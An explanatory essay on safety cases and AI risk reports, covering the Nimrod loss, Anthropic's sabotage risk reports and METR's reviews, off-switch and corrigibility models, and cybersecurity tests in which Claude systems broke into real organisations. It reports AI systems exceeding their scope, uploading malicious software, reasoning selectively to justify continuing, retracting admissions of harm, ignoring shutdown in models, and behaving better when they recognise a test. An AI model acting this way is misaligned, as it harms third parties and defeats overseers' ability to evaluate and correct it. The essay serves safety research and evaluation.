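On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot-air duct, a danger that had existed in the aircraft's design for decades.

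BAE Systems had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod fleet a few years before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. But the people involved widely assumed what the safety case was supposed to establish. They thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

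Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but the aircraft changed during that time. The original design, for example, had no equipment for refuelling in the air. The safety case also contained plenty of warning, since BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete.

Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, regards this kind of failure as a predictable result of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to discount the rest. In traditional hazard analysis, they instead look for ways the system could cause harm. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

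Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but reform them by calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate the equipment, rather than contractors, write them. Other defenders note that detailed rules also rest on assumptions, which the rule-writers made about designs they had never seen, and that a safety case at least puts such assumptions where people can challenge them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger and offer defeaters as a remedy, but the Nimrod case suggests that listing defeaters is not enough. Its list of open hazards was in effect a list of defeaters, and it changed nothing because nobody who accepted the case insisted on resolving them.

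Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases from AI alignment research borrow explicitly from safety engineering but have significant limitations by its standards. They use established methods to rework existing safety case sketches about deceptive AI systems and dangerous weapons. In industries with a long history of safety cases, engineers begin the hazard analysis while they can still change the design, and they base the safety argument on that analysis. An AI company that begins with a trained system and a set of test results is more likely to build its argument around whatever it happened to measure.

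### Anthropic's pilot report and METR's checklist

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, published a trial version of such an argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they had met a preset level of risk, and they wanted to describe the level of risk they believed existed. Their reasoning is close to Haddon-Cave's.

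The report is mainly about Claude Opus 4. It defines sabotage risk as the risk that an AI system acts harmfully on its own and thereby contributes to a later catastrophe. It makes three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
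- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The report (Anthropic, 2025) then applies these claims to nine pathways to harm, such as sabotaging AI safety research or distorting government decisions, and concludes that the overall risk is very low but not negligible. It gives no probability because Anthropic's staff didn't think they understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. The choice of pathways also depends on a claim about the world, since they focus on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where Anthropic believes an AI system would have the most power within reach.

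METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed drafts of the report from August to October. At the start, it sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain the answer. The assumptions included:

- Nobody had trained Opus 4 in a way that would quietly lower its measured abilities.
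- METR knew about any unusual tools or techniques that made it more capable.
- There was no known reason for its written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent.

Only the developer can know most of what the checklist covers, and tests on the finished system might not reveal it. METR therefore also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

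Anthropic first reported that its training had put only negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because some of the evidence for the report's second and third claims comes from reading that reasoning, and training can make reasoning look more innocent than it is. The report had depended on an assumption about Anthropic's own training that the company hadn't checked carefully enough, though nobody had lied or made an error of logic.

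METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without threatening the main conclusion. An earlier version of its review had 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version had 3 significant and 9 minor. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer in it.

One significant remaining issue was how the general claims connect to the pathways. Two of the three claims cover only complex tasks. METR pointed out that the report didn't explain why sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be complex, and that this complexity depends on Anthropic's own precautions. If a simple action were enough, those two claims would offer little reassurance. METR still agreed that all nine pathways contributed little risk. It also advised Anthropic to state more clearly which evidence would change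 the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

### A missing assumption about other companies

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, so Anthropic needed a different argument. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 again concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible, this time with eight pathways and four claims:

1. Anthropic's current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce an AI system with dangerous, coherent goals.
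2. Anthropic's alignment assessment, a collection of tests and investigations of the system's behaviour and goals, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment.
4. Limits on its ability to reason without showing it and to carry out long plans make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

Claim 2 is reassuring only to the extent that Claim 3 is true, since an assessment that can't detect dangerous goals would find none in any system. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks Claim 2 "Agree" and Claim 3 "Uncertain". METR accepted that the assessment had found no dangerous goals but was unsure how much that meant, partly because of evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Because of the same doubt, METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic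 about three of the eight pathways, where the reasoning relied on the alignment assessment.

Anthropic revised its report on 3 March, and METR then withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) changed the verdict on Claim 1 from "Mostly agree" to "Agree" but kept Claim 3 at "Uncertain". METR published both versions of the review on 12 March.

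The final section of Anthropic's report lists the claims that determine whether its conclusion also covers AI systems in the near future. METR said the list was missing an assumption that the 2025 report had included, that "No major AI developer other than Anthropic uses a Claude model at scale". This assumption matters because one of the report's eight pathways is sabotage of research at other AI developers. If a rival relied heavily on Claude and had weaker safeguards, the argument that this pathway is unlikely would be much less convincing.

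Elsewhere in its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it expects major technology companies to make substantial use of Claude, including "in some cases, other frontier AI developers". That may be compatible with the missing assumption, depending on what "at scale" means. But it suggests that the assumption was already close to failing, and outsiders cannot measure how close.

METR agreed that this pathway contributed little risk from Opus 4.6 itself, but its complaint was about later systems. An unlisted assumption can become false without anybody noticing, whereas somebody has to check a listed one before applying the old conclusion to a new system. No test of Claude can show whether this assumption holds either, because it is about what other companies do.

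### An assumption that had already failed

Anthropic's August 2026 report had to correct an earlier one. The company runs filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but according to a headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published a risk rating of "very low" during that time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted eleven months, and the company revised its earlier rating after discovering the problem. To find the problem, a reviewer would have had to check that the filters were running everywhere Anthropic thought they were, because even a careful reading of the earlier argument would not have revealed it.

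The August report raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning harm from an AI system's own goals or behaviour, from "very low" to "low". It also gave a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, including "Threat modeling is sufficient", which means that its list of ways to cause harm is good enough. Stating this explicitly is an improvement, because readers who think a pathway is missing can dispute a specific claim instead of having to infer the assumption from the list.

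Another of the eight claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". Four separate arguments support it, each of which alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. As an invented example, suppose the chance of such misalignment starts at 20% and each argument divides the odds by three, which reduces the chance to about 0.3%. Now suppose that all four arguments depend on the new AI system resembling earlier ones, and that there is a 10% chance it doesn't, in which case none of them lowers the odds. The overall chance is then about 2.3%, more than seven times as high. A reviewer would therefore want to know which assumptions the four arguments share.

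### Agreement for different reasons

In its review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but added that its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic's argument relied more on its alignment assessment and on experience with earlier Claude systems.

Suppose a developer and a reviewer both start with a 2% chance that a new AI system has dangerous hidden goals. The developer believes a clean alignment assessment makes this 20 times less likely, which gives 0.1%. The reviewer believes the assessment makes it only 4 times less likely, but that several uneventful weeks after release make it another 5 times less likely, which also gives 0.1%. Before the next system is released, there are no uneventful weeks to count, so after an equally clean assessment the developer will say 0.1% and the reviewer 0.5%. A regulator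 can't tell from their agreement about the first system which figure to use for the second.

METR's reliance on uneventful weeks also partly resembles the reliance on 30 years of Nimrod flights. The difference is that METR openly stated it as a reason for its conclusion, so readers can decide how much weight it deserves. A few uneventful weeks can rule out frequent, visible harm, but they are much weaker evidence against rare harm or sabotage whose effects would appear later.

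Another Anthropic report, from February 2026, had a wider gap between its evidence and its conclusion. It argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude system, automating research and development. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic's summary had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

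METR had a related worry about a survey in the sabotage report. In the final results, none of the 16 employees said that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR noted that three had initially said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have had good reasons, but the follow-up could also have pressured them.

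The February report's world model was also narrower than METR's. Its argument was about AI that fully automates research. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it, and that this could contribute to the same catastrophe. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

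In November 2026 METR and Anthropic again agreed about the risk, but this time differed over a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the AI systems Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was over a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test in Anthropic's policy is whether the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports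 that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

"Less than two" may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but a public reader would naturally picture a comfortable margin. Anyone with the private version knew that the estimate was nearly at the threshold and could easily be on the wrong side of it. METR's own estimate of the speed-up in October was about two, and it said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future AI systems and its overall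 rate of progress rather than what it had observed so far.

### What redaction does to a public reader

Public readers of these reports have less information than Anthropic or METR. In 2025 this made little difference. Anthropic removed small passages from the pilot report and marked each one, and METR judged the removals justified. The only removals that affected METR's assessment concerned how much computation went into training Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. The report on Opus 4.6 had five redacted passages, and METR said that redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions.

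A mark in the text shows only what Anthropic removed from the report, and some of what METR learned was never in it. METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and several of the answers led it to drop or downgrade an issue. For example, Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.5 to scan its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power. The public report says the scan failed to run on "a small minority" of the tasks. METR learned privately that this was 4% and that staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which reduced its concern. Someone who had only Anthropic's report would have been right to stay more worried than METR, even if they reasoned the same way.

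Redaction mattered much more in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. This concern is legitimate, since publishing the details might increase the risk that METR was assessing. But anyone relying on the public version must also assume that METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

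Readers have to guess what is missing, and their guesses can differ widely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. A sceptic could as easily suppose that the hidden evidence is ambiguous and that METR read too much into it. Readers cannot tell from the public documents which of them is right.

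The terms of a review affect what a reader can infer from it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, although METR says the only change it had to make was to reword one minor issue. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, but it made no redactions. Even an unused veto matters, because a reader can't tell whether an unfavourable review would have appeared. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could find gaps in the reasoning but had to accept the company's account of the facts.

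For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see which parts of the argument they are taking on trust.

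## When the AI system's own beliefs differ from its developer's

METR and Anthropic could compare their assumptions in writing, but an AI system's assumptions are harder to examine. They also affect the outcome more directly, because the system acts on them. The warehouse vehicle entered the wet aisle at full speed because its software represented the floor as dry. A general-purpose AI system has to represent much more, including what its users want, what it has permission to do, and whether the computers it can reach are real.

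"Belief" here means whatever in an AI system leads it to act as though something were true. Researchers look for beliefs in the reasoning a system writes as it works, in its answers to questions and in its actions. These sources can conflict.

### The off-switch game

One proposal for making an AI system safe is to keep it unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this idea with a game between a person and a robot. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It moves first, and can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

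Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will allow a good action and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot leaves the switch alone because the person knows something it doesn't. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting.

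Certainty becomes more dangerous once people make mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whichever kind of action it is. Acting is then worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better than acting only if

p < 1 − e.

The robot should wait only if it trusts its own judgement less than the person's. If the person is right 98% of the time, a robot that is 60% sure will wait, but one that is 99% sure will act.

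Now suppose the developer correctly puts the probability at 60%, while the robot is mistakenly 99% sure. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.7, so it bypasses the person for an expected gain of 0.1. By the developer's figure, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.8, so the robot's choice leaves the person 3.8 worse off on average. The developer can prove that a robot with the developer's beliefs would wait, but the proof doesn't cover this robot because its beliefs are different.

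*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs about the action and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. The result doesn't need the original paper's less realistic assumptions about probabilities, but a robot with wrong beliefs will still calculate with the wrong numbers.

### Wrong beliefs about what people want

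A robot can also be wrong about what people might conceivably care about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies robots that learn a person's values from the person's behaviour, using the framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Such a robot follows a shutdown command because the command is evidence that its plan is bad. Carey constructs scenarios in which the robot loses this incentive because of an error in its reward function, the formula that describes what the person might value.

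Suppose a warehouse robot assumes that the manager cares only about delivery times and keeping the robot away from people. The manager presses "stop" because a crate is leaking fumes. The robot is on schedule and nobody is near it, so under every theory it has, the plan is good and the command looks accidental. If it reasons correctly from those theories, it will carry on. The three theories about the floor that left out the compressor had the same problem, but here the omission also makes the robot ignore the person who could have corrected it.

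Carey argues for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small verified module working, rather than an entire reward function or set of starting probabilities being right. A switch that cuts power to the motors is similar, since it works whatever the software believes about the manager. Carey also describes problems with simple ways of getting such a guarantee from a system that learns values.

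Blind obedience can also harm people, because they sometimes give orders that work against their own interests. Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, conclude that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than a blindly obedient one by deciding when to obey. A robot whose model is missing features that the person cares about obeys less than it should. If the model instead has extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still does better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore suggest erring towards a more complex model, which resembles the advice to let a world model allow too much rather than too little.

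They also found a way for some robots to notice that their model is missing a feature. A robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders so far should nearly always obey the first order, since a single order will almost always fit some set of preferences. If the robot is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it can become more obedient.

### Specifications about outcomes and about beliefs

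A safety specification can be about outcomes, such as "The AI system never damages a real company's computers", or about the system's beliefs, such as "The AI system never does anything it believes would damage a real company's computers". Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule of the second kind for chatbots. The specification about beliefs looks easier to verify because it doesn't require a model of every computer the system might reach. But a system that mistakes a real computer for a simulated one can satisfy it and still damage the real one.

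A reader who cares about outcomes therefore needs assurance that the system's beliefs respond properly to evidence. Suppose a system starts with a 5% probability that a computer is real, then finds three independent signs, each ten times as likely on a real computer as on a simulated one. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%. A second system with the same starting belief and evidence stays at 5% because it dismisses each sign as a realistic detail of the simulation. The belief specification stops the first system and lets the second continue. Training that rewards finished tasks could favour the second.

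The specification also has to state how strong a belief must be to count. If finishing an exercise is worth 1 and attacking a real company is worth −1,000, going ahead with a 5% probability that the company is real has an expected value of 0.95 − 50, or about −49. The system would need to be more than 99.9% sure that the target was simulated for going ahead to make sense.

### Four tests with a live connection

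Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that several Claude systems broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and disclosed a fourth in September.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the AI system has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards it puts on released systems, to find out what the AI system can do. Running them this way is safe only if the test environment is sealed. Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that supplied the environments, both believed the environments were sealed, and the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies,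 the environments were connected to the internet.

At the start of each run, the developer, its partner and the AI system all held the same false belief, which the AI system had got from the developer. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look. The organisations it reached didn't know about the exercise, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

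The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and during them Claude saw a lot of evidence that neither company was watching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how differently the four systems interpreted it.

| AI system | How its reasoning described the targets | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued its attack in all four runs |
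| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and was preparing more when the session ended |
| An internal research system | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Broke into a company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Tried eight times to give up the task, but also broke into a third party's system |

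When Anthropic interrupted replays of the attack to question Opus 4.7, 89% of its answers correctly identified the target as a real company, but 75% said the model had permission. Its world model was mostly correct about the facts but wrong about the scope of the exercise, while Mythos 5 was wrong about the facts.

In the off-switch game, the robot can always let a person decide. No person was available to decide in these runs, and the early Opus 4.6 couldn't end its task because of a configuration error in Anthropic's software. Anthropic later replayed the research system's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The system gave up within four turns every time when the replay started from the point where it found that its original target had gone. It gave up within ten turns in 40% of cases when the replay started from a later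 point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real. An easy way to stop might therefore have prevented this attack without changing how the system judged evidence.

### What happened when Anthropic edited the evidence

Anthropic also used replays to test whether false beliefs had caused the attacks. It went back to a chosen moment in a run, changed what the AI system had seen and let the run continue. If an AI system attacks only because it believes the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should change both what it says and what it does.

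Such evidence mostly changed what Mythos 5 said. Signs of a real internet just before it committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Its conduct therefore does not seem to have depended on its false belief. A line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the software by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

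Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission. It interacted with the target company's system in about 69% of replays, and a record showing that the company was a long-established business barely changed this, lowering it to about 67%. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the share to about 23%, and nearly all of that interaction was reading without changing anything. A note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

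The research system stopped on its own in the original run, but in only 5.5% of replays from that point, each up to ten actions long. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

Reminders quickly lost their effect. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since that message. This suggests that part of the problem was the system's tendency to continue what it was already doing. That tendency also limits what the replays can show, because most began partway through a run, with the earlier harmful steps still visible to the system. Anthropic used other AI systems to classify the results, so comparisons between conditions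 are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Why Anthropic changed its assessment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. It reasoned that its own prompts had said there was no internet access, that exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, and that Claude's reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. It also noted that only the newest of the three systems had stopped, which was consistent with more advanced systems behaving better, though it warned against concluding much from three cases. The 5.5% result suggests that the stop was partly luck.

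By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them. It now identified two alignment problems: *biased reasoning*, in which a system interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Much of the evidence of bias came from asking separate copies of the same system to judge the same material. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the incident on its own, took 79% of the results as signs of a real system. The original copy's reasoning clearly did so for about 1%. Some difference is reasonable, because the original had been told that there was no internet, which made each sign of a real one easier to doubt. But a fair reader would have become less sure that the environment was simulated as those signs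 accumulated, and Mythos 5 became more sure. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of its answers to inserted questions. By the time it published the malicious software, it almost never did.

Other results also suggest that its stated confidence depended on more than the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, even a 1% chance would have been ten times too high to justify continuing. In general, when it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled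 back only 7% of the time.

The research system showed a milder bias. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence as signs of a real internet, while separate copies treated 66% that way. Unlike Mythos 5, it at least partly admitted the bias every time Anthropic asked. Methods for reading the systems' internal activity gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly.

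A false belief can also spread from an AI system to the software that supervises it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted the model's false belief that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed, so the July explanation was correct but incomplete. Sealing the environments would not have changed how Mythos 5 treats evidence, and users may deploy it in environments that nobody can seal.

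Anthropic found no single cause in training. It now considers it a mistake to have left out training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible and the AI system earns a reward only for accepting this. In a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more tasks aimed at such behaviour averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic also suggests that training mostly in simulations may make its systems inclined to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This habit can be hard to overcome. If a system has encountered 999 simulated websites for every real one and starts from those odds, a sign that is 1,000 times as likely on a real site as on a simulated one brings it only to about even odds.

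METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to transcripts and Anthropic's staff, which is far more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had when they reviewed the company's August risk report.

### How often the behaviour recurs

A handful of incidents can't show how often an AI system behaves this way, so Anthropic built exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Another AI system simulated the environment. Anthropic counted the runs in which the tested system did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a test of 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, compared with 31% and 33% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier.

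The problem also occurred in ordinary software and data tasks, not only in security exercises. When a system could complete such a task only by testing or crossing the boundary of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

In the security exercises, the systems caused severe harm only after concluding that something about the situation was fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it described the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. Mythos 5 was right that something was fake, which makes the results hard to interpret, because a system might justifiably take liberties in an obvious simulation that it would never take elsewhere. The AI system running the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment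 would produce.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person, whom it described in its reasoning as part of the exercise. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

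Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run inside a simulator. On long tasks, an AI system periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

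After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When the researchers let it continue instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

So the world model that Mythos 5 described when questioned differed from the one its actions seemed to follow. A specification about the system's beliefs would have to state which of the two counts. A verifier that relied on the system's answers would conclude that Mythos 5 knew the attack was harmful, and might wrongly predict that the system would hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training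 to test this.

Five of the six other AI systems in the comparison also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would harm real people: Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The exception was Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on what the systems were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the systems said and what they did in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

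They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so the file should not have changed the odds. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other system tested. Less capable Claude systems did better on this, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

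Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight AI systems through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below the 31% and 33% that Anthropic found. The scenarios differed, and AISI counted only attempts to deliver malicious code, while Anthropic counted several kinds of severe harm. Anthropic's results could contradict a developer's promise of "below 1%" based on AISI's test, so the developer would have to specify which actions the promise covers and in what setting.

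Two systems with the same rate can also refrain from attacking for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but the main reason in GPT-5.5's reasoning was practical obstacles, while in Opus 5.5's it was that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave where an attack was easier.

### Evaluation awareness

An AI system's beliefs about being tested can distort test results in either direction. If it believes its surroundings are simulated, it may do things it would not do to real people, and the test will overestimate the danger. If it believes its alignment is being tested, it may behave better than usual, and the test will underestimate the danger. Strictly, a test measures only how the system behaves when it has the same beliefs about its situation as it had during the test.

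Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises an alignment test, which happens in a proportion q of runs, and misbehaves at a rate r in the others. The test will show a rate of

(1 − q) × r.

If a system recognises 90% of its tests (q = 0.9) and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of unrecognised situations, its measured failure rate will be 1%. Adding more runs helps less than it normally would, because only the unrecognised ones are informative about the system's behaviour elsewhere. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 runs without a failure would normally put the failure rate below 0.3%. If the system recognised 900 of them as tests, N is 100 and the limit rises to 3%.

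Nobody can measure q directly. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the suspicion, or Mythos 5 may have had suspicions that it didn't write down. Newer Claude systems recognised the purpose much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. In their replays of the incident, Opus 5.5 often appeared to hold back because it suspected a test.

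By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were. The researchers excluded it from the replays because they couldn't be confident how to interpret its behaviour there. Its 32% attack rate in the larger evaluation might overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

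Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing misbehaviour just because an AI system says that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some systems say the same in real use. If a system causes harm only when it believes it is in a simulation, the risk in real use is the probability that it mistakes reality for a simulation, multiplied by the probability that it then does harm. In a hypothetical example, a system that made this mistake in 2% of real tasks and did harm in 40% of those would do harm in 0.8% of real tasks. Testing in a simulator can help to estimate the second probability but not the first, because the system's belief that it is in a simulation is true there.

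## How users misread guarantees

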